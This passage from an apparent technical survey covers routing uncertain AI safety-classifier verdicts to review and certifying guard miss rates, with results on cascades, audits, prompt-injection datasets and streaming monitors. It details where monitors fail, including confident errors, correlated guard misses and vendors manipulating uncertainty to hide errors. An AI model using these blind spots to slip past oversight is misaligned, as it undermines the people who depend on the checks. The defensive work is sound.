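| 3 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Allow | **Harmful** | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Allow | Harmless | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | Flag | Harmful | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Allow | Harmless | 60% | 17% |
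| 7 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Flag | Harmful | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Flag | **Harmless** | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Allow | Harmless | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Flag | **Harmless** | 100% | 30% |

The last two columns give the risk–coverage curve. An operator with time for three reviews escalates items 8 to 10, which lowers the selective risk (the error rate on items not escalated) from 30% to 14%. The remaining error is item 3, a harmful item that the classifier labels harmless with 97% confidence. The operator would have to review eight of the ten items to reach it. Reviewing more items can raise the selective risk, because that one error then makes up a larger share of the items that remain.

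The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, which is 0.187 here. A random order would give 0.3 on average, equal to the overall error rate. A perfect order would put the three errors last and give 0.065. In general, a classifier with accuracy $a$ and a perfect order makes no errors up to coverage $a$, and its selective risk at a higher coverage $c$ is $1-a/c$. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between this ideal curve and the real one the selective classification gap.

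AURC gives confident errors a very large weight, according to Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. With ten items, an error on the most confident item adds 0.293 to the area, and an error on the least confident adds 0.010. In the example, item 3 accounts for about three quarters of the AURC. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the undetected errors by all items, including the escalated ones, before averaging across coverages. An error on the most confident item then counts ten times as much as one on the least confident, instead of 29 times. Confident misses deserve a heavy weight in safety work, but AURC's weighting comes from including coverages such as 10%, at which hardly anyone would run a system. An operator choosing between classifiers should compare their selective risk at the coverage its review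 team can support.

### Ranking and calibration

An operator that always reviews the least confident fifth of its traffic only needs confidence scores that rank items well. Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking, so the same items go to review with or without it. An operator that escalates everything below a fixed confidence also needs the scores themselves to be accurate. Hu fitted a temperature of 6.2 for Gemma-2-9B, which lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.68. A rule that escalates items below 0.9 would escalate that item only after scaling.

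Escalation by cost also needs calibrated scores, because its thresholds are probabilities. A fixed quota needs them too if misses are worse than wrong blocks, because the items most worth reviewing are then not the ones with the lowest confidence, as shown earlier.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the selective classification gap to five sources: label noise, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking of cases by confidence, too little data, and practical problems such as a change in traffic. They found that recalibration has little effect on the ranking if it never swaps the order of two confidences. Better confidence signals, such as those that use the network's internal features or combine several models, helped more.

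For a two-label classifier, however, a correction can keep the order of the harm scores and still change the order of the confidences. Suppose a model flags too much, and Platt scaling subtracts 1 from every log-odds. A flagged item scored 0.85 drops to 0.68. An allowed item scored 0.20 drops to 0.08, so its confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.92. The flagged item now has the lower confidence of the two, which is right for a model whose flags are often wrong. Platt scaling can therefore improve the choice of cases to review when a classifier errs mostly in one direction, which temperature scaling can't do.

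### What reviewing the least confident items achieves

Hu measured selective risk for six general-purpose LLMs on the balanced set of seven benchmarks. The last column follows from the others.

| Model | Error rate without review | After reviewing 20% | After reviewing 50% | Errors in the reviewed half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.073 | 0.044 | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.126 | 0.084 | 76% |
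| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.137 | 0.084 | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.120 | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.290 | 0.247 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.433 | 0.332 | 64% |

Reviewing the least confident answers reduced the error rate on the remaining items for every model, and by more than reviewing a random selection would have. But the benefit varied widely. The least confident fifth of Qwen2.5-32B's answers contained 57% of its errors, while the same fifth for Llama-3.1-8B contained 25%, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. All six models are right on more than half of the items, so if a model's errors were always its least confident answers, every figure in the 50% column would be zero, but Llama is still wrong on a third of the answers it is most sure of.

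OLMo has a low ECE, but its confidence ranking is the worst of the six models. Its AURC is 0.246, about three quarters of what a random ranking would give, while Qwen2.5-32B's is 0.048, about a third of its own random-ranking value. Some of OLMo's poor ranking comes from comparing confidences across different kinds of content. When Hu ranked items separately within each benchmark, OLMo's selective risk at 50% coverage fell from 0.247 to 0.193. An operator with distinct streams of traffic could try a separate threshold for each.

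Among the dedicated guards, WildGuard had the lowest AURC (0.069), followed by Aegis (0.083), Llama Guard 3 (0.094) and ShieldGemma (0.174). The general-purpose models averaged 0.140 on the same items.

These error rates count misses and false alarms equally, and half of the benchmark items are harmful. On live traffic, a low selective risk may only mean that harm is rare. An operator should draw separate curves for flagged and allowed items, because only the curve for allowed items shows how many harmful items pass without review.

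### Training a second model to predict mistakes

The classifier's confidence is only one clue that it may be wrong. Bachar and colleagues combined several clues in a second model, which estimates the probability that a moderator LLM's verdict is correct. Its inputs fall into three groups:

- token probabilities for the verdict, such as the highest probability, its lead over the runner-up, and the entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are);
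- the confidence that the LLM states, both as a number and as a band from "very low" to "very high";
- whether the LLM answered "inconclusive" instead of yes or no, and whether it blamed missing evidence or an unclear policy.

The second model is a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, followed by a recalibration step. The only LLM internals it needs are the token probabilities. Bachar and colleagues also tried features from the LLM's written reasoning but dropped them because asking the LLM to reason first inflated its confidence.

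The tests used 1,680 English texts from OpenAI's moderation dataset and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. Each text has several category labels, and each label counted as a separate case, so the texts gave about 3,500 training cases and 900 test cases. The videos gave about 800 and 300. For gpt-4o-mini on text, the AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.836 with the best confidence rule and 0.935 with the second model. Under the paper's cost formula, trusting every verdict cost $127, the best confidence rule cost $132, and the second model cost $38. The second model needed 148 reviews, and the confidence rule needed 331.

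The $38 is too low because of the double counting described earlier. The following figures count each error once, in units where an undetected error costs 1 and a review costs 0.64. Trusting every verdict costs 150, because the test set contains 150 wrong verdicts. The second model's 148 reviews cost about 95, and its reported F1 scores imply that it leaves about 45 errors undetected, for a total of about 140. The confidence rule costs 212 for reviews alone. The second model is therefore far better than the confidence rule, but it saves about 7% compared with no review, not 70%. A threshold chosen with a corrected formula would escalate less and might save more.

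Escalations can fall even when ranking barely improves. For gpt-4o on text, they fell from 275 to 151 while the AUROC hardly changed (from 0.905 to 0.906). This improvement probably comes mostly from where the threshold lies.

On video, the reported cost fell from $37 to $22 for gpt-4o-mini, but the second model did no better than the best confidence rule for three of the nine LLMs. For two of the nine, it cost more than trusting every verdict, even by the generous formula. Bachar and colleagues balanced the data by removing many correct verdicts, so an operator who copies the method has to recalibrate the second model on ordinary traffic.

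The "inconclusive" answers can also help decide who should review a case. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and cases with an unclear policy to whoever maintains the policy. Reviewers who have to guess what a rule means will not make the label more reliable.

### Cascades from cheap guards to expensive ones

Escalated cases often go to another model. In a cascade, a guard that uses little compute checks everything and passes some items to one that uses more. Anthropic tested cascades in which a low-compute filter clears inputs that are almost certainly safe and its largest classifier checks the rest. The best filters reused the main model's computation. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and another was made by retraining a single layer. These filters cut compute more than tenfold without significantly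 reducing the system's performance.

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (2026) applies the idea to 18 guards from four families on ten benchmarks. The guards' ECE ranged from 6% to 28% before recalibration and fell below 2.5% in most cases afterwards. A cascade from a 2-billion-parameter guard to an 8-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy and cost 55% less. If cost is proportional to size, running the small guard on every item costs 25% as much as running the large one. That leaves 20% for the large guard, so the cascade must have escalated about a fifth of the items.

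Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *SafeRoute* that the small guard's uncertainty is the wrong signal for choosing which cases to escalate. They paired the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. On the WildGuardMix test set, the small guard has an F1 score of 0.670 and the large one 0.709. A perfect router, which uses the large guard only where the small one is wrong and the large one is right, would reach 0.815 while sending only 5.3% of items to the large guard. It would outperform the large guard alone because it keeps the small guard's verdict wherever only the small one is right.

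Their real router is a small neural network that reads the small guard's last internal layer. Lee and colleagues labelled each training item 1 if only the large guard got it right and 0 otherwise, and added seven paraphrases per item because the first kind was rare. They compared the router with a rule that escalates when the small guard's confidence is below about 89%. These are averages over six benchmarks, from the corrected version of the paper:

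| Method | Routing F1 | Safety F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small guard only | – | 0.672 |
| Large guard only | – | 0.750 |
| Confidence rule | 0.346 | 0.739 |
| Confidence rule after temperature scaling | 0.259 | 0.750 |
| SafeRoute | 0.505 | 0.755 |

Routing F1 measures how well a method picks out the items that only the large guard gets right. SafeRoute used the large guard for 19.7% of items and took about half as long as running the large guard on everything. The confidence rule, which escalates an item when the small guard's confidence is below 89%, routed worse after temperature scaling. The scaling lowered the small guard's confidence but the cutoff didn't change, so many more items went to the large guard. Recalibrating a guard without resetting its escalation threshold can therefore undo most of the time a cascade saves.

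A higher F1 score does not guarantee fewer misses. On WildGuardMix, SafeRoute raised the share of flags that were correct from 68% to 84%, but the miss rate rose from 34% to 36%. The large guard misses 38% of harmful items there, more than the small one, so escalating an item that the small guard correctly flagged can release it. An operator worried mainly about misses should check the large guard's miss rate before letting it override the small one.

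### Escalating for the expected gain

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for a cascade of two models. The system should pass on an item $x$ when

$$
P(\text{second model right} \mid x) - P(\text{first model right} \mid x) > c,
$$

where $c$ is the cost of calling the second model, as a fraction of the cost of an error. Suppose the first guard is 60% likely to be right about a piece of dark satire and 80% likely to be right about a coded drug request. A larger guard would be right 62% of the time on the satire, because even people disagree about it, and 99% of the time on the drug request. Escalation adds two percentage points in one case and 19 in the other, but a confidence rule would escalate the satire first.

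Ranking by doubt alone is optimal if it gives the same order as ranking by the gain from escalation, as it does, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on every item. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which the orders can differ. The second model may be a specialist that is good only on some topics. Some labels may be so noisy that neither model can predict them. The traffic may also have changed since training, so that the first model's confidence is no longer reliable. A safety operator can easily face all three at once, with a specialist biology classifier, a vague policy and users who invent new jailbreaks. If misses and wrong blocks are not equally harmful, escalation is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the fee.

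The operator cannot compute the gain from escalating an item without running the second model, but it can train a predictor of that gain on past items that both models have classified. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* for a probe that detects high-stakes conversations. For each training item, they took the probability the expert model assigned to the correct label and subtracted the probability the probe assigned to it. They then trained a second probe to predict this difference from the same activations the first probe uses.

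Two of their cases show how the approaches differ. In the first, the first probe correctly gave an MRI report on a wrist a score of 0.051, while the expert wrongly scored it near 1. The confidence rule escalated the report, replacing a right answer with a wrong one. In the second, a user asked how to damage someone's car and the assistant explained how to pierce a tyre. The first probe was confidently wrong, so the confidence rule did not escalate the exchange, but the second probe did.

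With a strong expert (Gemma-3-27B) and a budget for escalating 35% of items, the gain rule was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the confidence rule. With a weak expert that was worse than the probe on average, the advantage was 6.6 points. The gain rule also stopped escalating to the weak expert at about 35% of items, even when the budget allowed 80%. Having to use the whole budget would have meant sending the weak expert many items it was likely to get wrong.

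The predicted gains were still rough, with a rank correlation with the true gains of only 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one. Jitkrittum and colleagues also warn that a learned rule may add nothing if the first model's confidence is already accurate and the second model is close to the best possible. The extra work is most worthwhile when the next judge has known weak spots, which an operator can check for by comparing the judge's error rate across topics, languages and types of attack.

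### Errors the classifier is sure about

A confidence rule misses item 3 of the ten-item example at any feasible level of review. Confident errors like this are common. In Hu's test, Qwen2.5-32B ranks its classifications by confidence better than the other five models, yet one in six of its errors is still among the half it is most confident in. A gain rule can catch confident errors that resemble past ones, as in the tyre example, but it has no past examples of a new kind of attack to learn from. Three other checks do not rely on the classifier's own confidence.

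In a random audit, the operator labels a random sample of the items that the system decided by itself. If one in 45 allowed items is harmful, as in classifier C's low group, a sample of 149 has a 96% chance of containing at least one. Audits are much less effective against rare attacks. If 100 attacks get through in a million items a day, an audit of 1,000 items a day finds one about every ten days, by which time about 1,000 have succeeded. Audits therefore measure confident errors rather than stop them. They also provide training data that escalated items can't. An operator that labels only escalated items never sees a confident error, so any recalibration or second model it fits on those labels won't account for such errors.

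Cases where two guards disagree are candidates for escalation because at least one guard must be wrong, even if both are confident. But guards tend to make the same mistakes. In the *SafeRoute* experiments on WildGuardMix, the small guard is wrong on about 11% of items and the large one on about 8.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1% of items. The reported scores for a perfect router, which fails only when both guards are wrong, put the actual share at 5.6%. Comparing the two guards would therefore reveal about half of the small guard's errors, and 26% of all harmful items get past both guards.

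Two versions of Llama Guard 3 are closely related, so disagreement between guards trained on different data may be a more useful signal. Counting votes among five answers from one model is a poor substitute. In Hu's test, it gave Qwen2.5-32B a worse AURC (0.115) than token probabilities did (0.048). For those who train their own classifier, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) proposes combining the predictions of versions saved during training, which takes less compute.

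**Novelty detection** compares an item's internal representation with those of labelled items and escalates the item if it is far from all of them. This can catch an unfamiliar language, file format or encoding even when the classifier's confidence is high. It fails when an attacker phrases a harmful request in familiar words, and it also escalates harmless new topics. An operator can test a detector by leaving one type of attack out of the reference data and counting how many examples of that attack the detector escalates.

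Model owners can also manipulate escalation signals. Rabanser shows that they can alter a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny service to chosen users, while overall accuracy stays high. For instance, a vendor could artificially raise a guard's uncertainty on one group's requests so that they all wait for review. Rabanser's defence combines calibration audits with cryptographic proof that the vendor is running the audited model.

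### How reliable and how busy the reviewers are

All of this assumes that the final judge is better than the classifier. Published agreement figures mostly don't test that assumption, because they compare machines with people or with existing labels. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) compared WildGuard's harmfulness labels with human labels on 200 items. The two sets of labels agreed on 94% of the items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). WildGuard labelled 42% of the items harmful, and the human annotators labelled 37% harmful.

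Hu had two LLMs from different companies relabel 150 benchmark items. Their kappas with the original labels were 0.89 and 0.87. On the 25 items from the Aegis benchmark, those kappas fell to 0.68 and 0.61, although the two LLMs' kappa with each other was 0.91. The LLMs seem to have read the policy differently from the Aegis labellers, which fits these results better than random mistakes do, but 25 items are weak evidence.

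Neither comparison measures how often two reviewers agree on escalated cases, which are harder than average because the system escalates cases where its classification is uncertain. An operator can measure this by giving a random sample of escalated cases to two reviewers who see neither each other's decision nor the classifier's. If they often disagree, one review does not settle a case, and the operator should clarify the policy before hiring more reviewers. Two reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer because they share a misreading. Mixing a few cases with carefully established answers into the normal queue gives a direct estimate of the reviewer's miss rate and false-alarm rate for the cost calculation.

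Workload limits human review even more than accuracy does. Bachar and colleagues' second model escalated between 16% and 26% of the text cases. For a service handling a million items a day, 16% is 160,000 reviews. At one minute each, that is about 2,700 hours of work a day, or more than 440 people each reviewing for six hours. At an escalation rate of 1%, 28 people would be enough. Large services therefore need to run a cascade of models first and send reviewers only the cases that the best model cannot settle.

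LLMs can also shorten each review. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes LLMs deciding easy cases automatically and, on hard ones, giving human experts the relevant policy clauses and reasons, so that reviewers don't have to search a long rulebook. But if the same LLM misjudged the case originally, its reasons may persuade the reviewer to repeat the mistake. A safer design shows the policy clauses first and reveals the LLM's verdict only after the reviewer has recorded a decision.

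## Certifying an error rate with held-out data

Once an operator has fixed its thresholds and escalation rule, it can use a labelled sample to put an upper bound on the miss rate, the share of harmful items the system will miss in future traffic. The sample can't have been used to train, recalibrate or tune the system, and its items have to be drawn independently from the same distribution as future traffic. The classifier can be of any kind, and its scores may be badly calibrated. The bound can go lower when the sample contains more harmful items, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them.

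### The Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson bounds

Suppose the system misses $k$ of the $n$ harmful items in the sample, and call its true miss rate $R$. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, covers any loss between 0 and 1. The probability that the sample average falls $t$ or more below the true average is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a chosen failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

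$$
R \le \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},
$$

which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence $\delta$ is 0.05, and with 300 harmful items the second term is 7.1 percentage points. Six misses therefore give a bound of 9.1%.

The Clopper–Pearson bound, from 1934, is the exact binomial calculation used earlier for error rates. A miss is a yes-or-no event, so the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. If the true miss rate were 3%, about 20% of samples would contain six or fewer misses. At 3.9%, only 5% would. The bound $U$ is the rate at which this probability has dropped to $\delta$:

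$$
\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i} = \delta.
$$

| Misses in 300 harmful items | Observed miss rate | Clopper–Pearson, 95% | Hoeffding, 95% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 6 | 2% | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| 30 | 10% | 13.3% | 17.1% |
| 150 | 50% | 54.9% | 57.1% |

Hoeffding's margin is the same in every row because it must cover a rate of 50%, where outcomes vary most. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, prove that the Clopper–Pearson bound is never higher than Hoeffding's, so it is the better choice for misses and false alarms. Graded losses, such as the Brier penalty, need a bound that doesn't assume yes-or-no events. A common choice is the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which refines Hoeffding's and gives about 4.5% for six misses in 300.

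Statistical software often returns a two-sided interval, which splits $\delta$ between the two ends. For six misses, the upper end of that interval is 4.3%, which is a valid upper bound but higher than necessary for an operator who only wants to cap the rate.

### How many harmful items a cap requires

If the classifier misses none of $n$ harmful test items, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its miss rate is $1-\delta^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$ at 95% confidence. The table shows how many harmful items an operator needs to certify a given miss rate.

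| Cap on the miss rate | No miss in the sample | One miss in the sample | No miss, Hoeffding |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 150 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 1,497,867 |

An operator who plans for exactly 2,995 items can certify the cap only if the sample contains no misses. Even if the true miss rate is 0.05%, half the cap, a sample of that size contains at least one miss about 78% of the time.

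Only harmful items count towards these numbers. If 1% of traffic is harmful, an operator would have to label about 300,000 randomly sampled items to find 2,995 harmful ones. Most operators will instead collect attacks from testers or past incidents, and the bound then covers future attacks only if they resemble the collected ones. Harmless items are plentiful, so a bound on the false-alarm rate is much easier to get. Some bounds for fine-tuned classifiers don't need held-out data.

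### Why trying many rules breaks the bound

The 95% confidence level applies to a single rule that the operator fixed before looking at the sample. If the cap on the miss rate is 5% and the sample has 300 harmful items, a rule passes if it misses at most 8 of them, because 9 misses give an upper bound of 5.2%. A rule whose true miss rate is just above 5% will pass by luck about 3.4% of the time. If the operator tries 20 such rules and their errors are unrelated, there is a 50% chance that at least one passes and is deployed with a false certificate.

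The same problem arises when an operator tests several thresholds, picks the one with the best result and reports its bound as if it were the only one tested. The effect is weaker than with unrelated rules because neighbouring thresholds make mostly the same errors. Choosing among different prompts or models is closer to choosing among unrelated rules.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a rule as a series of hypothesis tests and correct for their number. With the simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, the procedure for a miss rate has five steps:

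1. List $N$ candidate rules before looking at the held-out data, and choose the cap $\alpha$ and the failure probability $\delta$.
2. For each rule, state the hypothesis that its true miss rate is above $\alpha$.
3. Count the rule's misses $k$ and compute a p-value, the probability that a rule with a true miss rate of exactly $\alpha$ would have $k$ or fewer misses.
4. Certify every rule whose p-value is at most $\delta/N$. If there is none, certify nothing.
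5. Deploy any certified rule, for example the one that passes the most harmless traffic.

Each rule that violates the cap has at most a $\delta/N$ chance of being certified, so the chance of certifying any such rule is at most $\delta$. Every certified rule therefore meets the cap with probability at least $1-\delta$ simultaneously, which lets the operator reuse the same data in step 5 to choose among them.

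Suppose an operator tests five blocking thresholds on 300 harmful items, with a 5% cap on the error rate and $\delta = 0.05$. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.01 for each threshold.

| Block at or above | Misses | Harmless items passed | p-value | Certified with Bonferroni | Certified in fixed sequence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 70% | 0.000003 | Yes | Yes |
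| 0.02 | 3 | 82% | 0.0002 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.05 | 5 | 90% | 0.002 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.10 | 8 | 94% | 0.034 | No | Yes |
| 0.20 | 14 | 97% | 0.46 | No | No |

The operator can block at 0.05 and pass 90% of harmless items. This result depends on the choice of p-value. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) states the algorithm with Hoeffding's p-value, which is $e^{-2n(\alpha-k/n)^2}$ when the observed rate $k/n$ is below the cap $\alpha$. For 300 items and a 5% cap, this p-value is 0.22 even with no misses, so the operator could certify nothing.

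The last column of the table shows fixed-sequence testing, which *Learn then Test* also covers. The operator starts with the most cautious threshold, tests each one in turn at the full 0.05, and stops at the first failure. The 0.05 doesn't need to be divided by $N$, because the procedure can certify a bad rule only if it passes the first bad rule in the sequence, which happens with probability at most 0.05. The operator must fix the order without looking at the held-out data. For the miss rate of a single classifier, the natural order is from the lowest blocking threshold up, since raising the threshold can only add misses.

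Other choices have no such order. For example, an operator who sets thresholds for two guards, with 20 settings each, has 400 candidate pairs. Bonferroni then allows at most 2 misses in 300, compared with 8 for a single rule. *Learn then Test* describes ways to allocate less of the error budget to unpromising candidates and to cap several error rates at once.

### Conformal risk control bounds an average

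Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a cheaper procedure with a weaker guarantee. For misses, the operator picks the highest threshold that satisfies

$$
\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.
$$

With 300 items and a cap of 5%, this allows 14 misses, because 15/301 is 4.98%. In the example above, the operator could block at a threshold of 0.20 and pass 97% of harmless items. The sample can also be smaller, since a cap of 0.1% requires 999 harmful items with no misses, whereas Clopper–Pearson requires 2,995.

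The proof adds the next harmful item to the sample, making 301. If the items are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the highest threshold that misses at most 5% of all 301 misses the new item with probability at most 5%. The operator hasn't seen the new item, so the extra 1 in the formula counts it as a miss. This makes the operator's threshold no higher than the one based on all 301 items. Since lowering the threshold can't increase misses, the operator's threshold also misses the new item with probability at most 5%.

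As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) spells out, the resulting average runs over both the calibration data and the test item. It does not bound the miss rate of the threshold that one particular sample produced. If the operator can choose any threshold and no two scores are equal, the exact distribution is easy to work out:

| Rule for a 5% cap, 300 harmful items | Misses allowed | Average true miss rate | Samples that lead to a true rate above 5% |
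|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conformal risk control | 14 | 5.0% | 46% |
| Fixed-sequence testing | 8 | 3.0% | 3.4% |

For one calibration sample in ten, conformal risk control gives a threshold with a true miss rate above 6.6%. An operator who calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year may have drawn such a sample and won't know it. The method's guarantee on the average miss rate across samples is more useful to a vendor that calibrates separately for hundreds of customers, because the high and low miss rates partly cancel out.

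*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses conformal risk control to decide when a primary model should hand a choice to a more cautious guardian model or a person. The system hands over the choice when the primary model's best option leads the others by too little. Conformal risk control does not bound the long-run frequency of undesirable events under one fixed threshold, although the paper describes its guarantee as a limit on their long-run frequency.

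The method also requires a loss that never rises as the rule becomes more cautious. Misses meet this condition, but the share of flags that are wrong can rise or fall as the threshold changes. For losses like this, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the cap. Two later papers partly restore the guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that with $m$ candidate settings the average loss exceeds the cap by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\ln m/n}$. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof really depends on stability, which means that one extra data point barely changes the chosen rule.

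### Certifying a prompt when there is no score

A hosted model that returns only a verdict has no threshold to adjust, but the operator can still change the system prompt, the standing instruction that defines what the model should block. Jawad and colleagues propose two procedures for finding a prompt that passes as much harmless traffic as possible while keeping the miss rate under a certified cap. They set $\delta$ to 0.10, so each certificate has 90% confidence.

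Certified prompt search (CPS) applies Learn then Test to prompts. It draws 20 random samples from the training data and runs an existing prompt optimizer, GEPA, on each. It then tests the 20 resulting prompts on held-out attacks, computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each at a failure probability of 0.10/20, and keeps those whose bound is under the cap. It returns whichever of these prompts lets through the largest number of harmless items.

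CRISP writes new prompts during the search. In each of 20 rounds, a model rewrites the best certified prompt to let through harmless items that it wrongly blocks. The model also rewrites the most promising uncertified prompt to catch attacks that it misses. Later prompts now depend on earlier test results, which would normally spoil the held-out data. CRISP limits the damage with a method called Guess-and-Check:

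- It first computes a bound on the training data, and rejects the prompt if this guess is above the cap.
- Otherwise it checks the guess against the held-out attacks. If the guess was the more cautious of the two bounds, the search learns only that the check succeeded.
- If the check fails, the search receives a rounded estimate, and the failure uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget is gone, the search stops.

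The confidence required also rises with every check, to pay for the repeated use of the same data.

Of the four datasets, BIPIA contains instructions hidden in outside content such as web pages, and Deepset contains direct attacks typed by users. The other two test whether a guard detects a response that leaks a confidential system prompt or someone's private data. Jawad and colleagues used 20% of each dataset for writing prompts, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test. The certification sets contained 903, 149, 140 and 889 harmful items respectively.

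For the two prompt-injection datasets they tried caps of 10%, 20% and 30% with two judge models. Each cell gives the miss rate and the share of harmless items passed on the final test:

| Judge and dataset | Cap | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-4o-mini, BIPIA | 10% | 6% / 84% | 2% / 58% |
| | 20% | 12% / 86% | 11% / 86% |
| | 30% | 25% / 88% | 20% / 86% |
| gpt-4o-mini, Deepset | 10% | None certified | 2% / 83% |
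| | 20% | 5% / 97% | 13% / 95% |
| | 30% | 16% / 96% | 11% / 96% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, BIPIA | 10% | None certified | 1% / 78% |
| | 20% | None certified | 14% / 85% |
| | 30% | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, Deepset | 10% | None certified | 4% / 94% |
| | 20% | 9% / 99% | 5% / 99% |
| | 30% | 15% / 100% | 9% / 100% |

Every certified prompt's error rate stayed under its cap on the final test. A looser cap generally let more harmless traffic through, with most of the increase coming as the cap rose from 10% to 20%.

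CPS certified no prompt in 4 of the 12 settings, for two reasons. Deepset is small, with only 149 attacks. With 20 candidate prompts, a prompt can miss at most 5 of those attacks (3.4%) and still be certified at a 10% cap, while a single prompt tested alone could miss 9. BIPIA has enough attacks that a prompt could miss about 16% of them and still be certified at a 20% cap. None of the 20 prompts for gpt-5.4-mini did that well, probably because GEPA optimizes average accuracy and gives no extra weight to catching attacks. One GEPA prompt for this judge missed 40% of the BIPIA attacks in the final test.

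CRISP found a certified prompt in all 12 settings, but with gpt-4o-mini on BIPIA at the 10% cap, it blocked 42% of harmless items, compared with 16% for CPS. One reason may be that a CRISP prompt must also get under the cap on the smaller training set.

On the two leak datasets, at a cap of 30%, both procedures again met the cap:

| Dataset | CPS | CRISP | An ordinary optimizer, ProTeGi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
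| System-prompt leaks | 21% / 78% | 8% / 60% | 15% / 78% |
| Private data | 15% / 97% | 22% / 96% | 13% / 93% |

ProTeGi also stayed under 30% without a certificate and did about as well overall, so certification added a guarantee here but didn't produce a better prompt.

Jawad and colleagues also redrew the BIPIA split 50 times and reran CRISP with gpt-4o-mini. At a 20% cap, it certified a prompt in 49 of the 50 runs, and all 49 stayed under the cap on the test data. At a 30% cap, it certified a prompt in all 50 runs, and all stayed under the cap. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the caps, so the procedure loses some harmless traffic by keeping the miss rate lower than required. The 50 splits reuse one pool of attacks, so they are weaker evidence than 50 fresh samples would be.

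The caps are loose, since a prompt certified at 10% may let through 100 of every 1,000 attacks. Certifying one of 20 prompts at 1% would take 528 attacks without a miss, and the Deepset and system-prompt sets are both far smaller.

### Certificates for a stream of tokens

A guard that reads a response as the main model writes it makes a decision at every step. If each of 500 tokens had a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, and the chances were independent, 39% of harmless responses would be interrupted, so a certificate per token is of little use. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a false alarm as any alarm during a safe stream. Its monitor computes a safety score at each step, which can be a token, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation, and raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold. Each stream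 then has a single yes-or-no outcome, so the methods above apply unchanged.

They calibrated the threshold with conformal risk control and with a Hoeffding–Bentkus bound at high confidence. Both methods controlled the false alarm rate on mathematical reasoning and on two sets of harmful conversations. As expected, conformal risk control caught more of the wrong mathematical answers, because its threshold is less conservative. They also tested a more complex method that learns how scores behave at each step. It caught more errors in some tests but raised alarms later. On mathematics, the simple threshold stopped wrong answers about halfway through.

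These certificates cover only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would get a perfect certificate. On conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming data, scored by Llama Guard, the monitors met their false-alarm caps but missed more than a fifth of the harmful conversations. On another dataset, with a verifier trained to judge partial responses, they caught nearly all the harmful cases. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a similar certificate for misses, which needs labelled harmful streams.

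### Certificates for the fields of a tool call

An AI agent acts by filling in the fields of a tool call, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. Text from an untrusted web page may reasonably influence the body, but it should never choose the recipient. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, show how a certificate for the average field can hide failures in the fields that matter. If fields of role $r$ make up a share $p_r$ of all fields, a cap $\alpha$ on the overall violation rate guarantees only that

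$$
\text{violation rate in role } r \le \frac{\alpha}{p_r}.
$$

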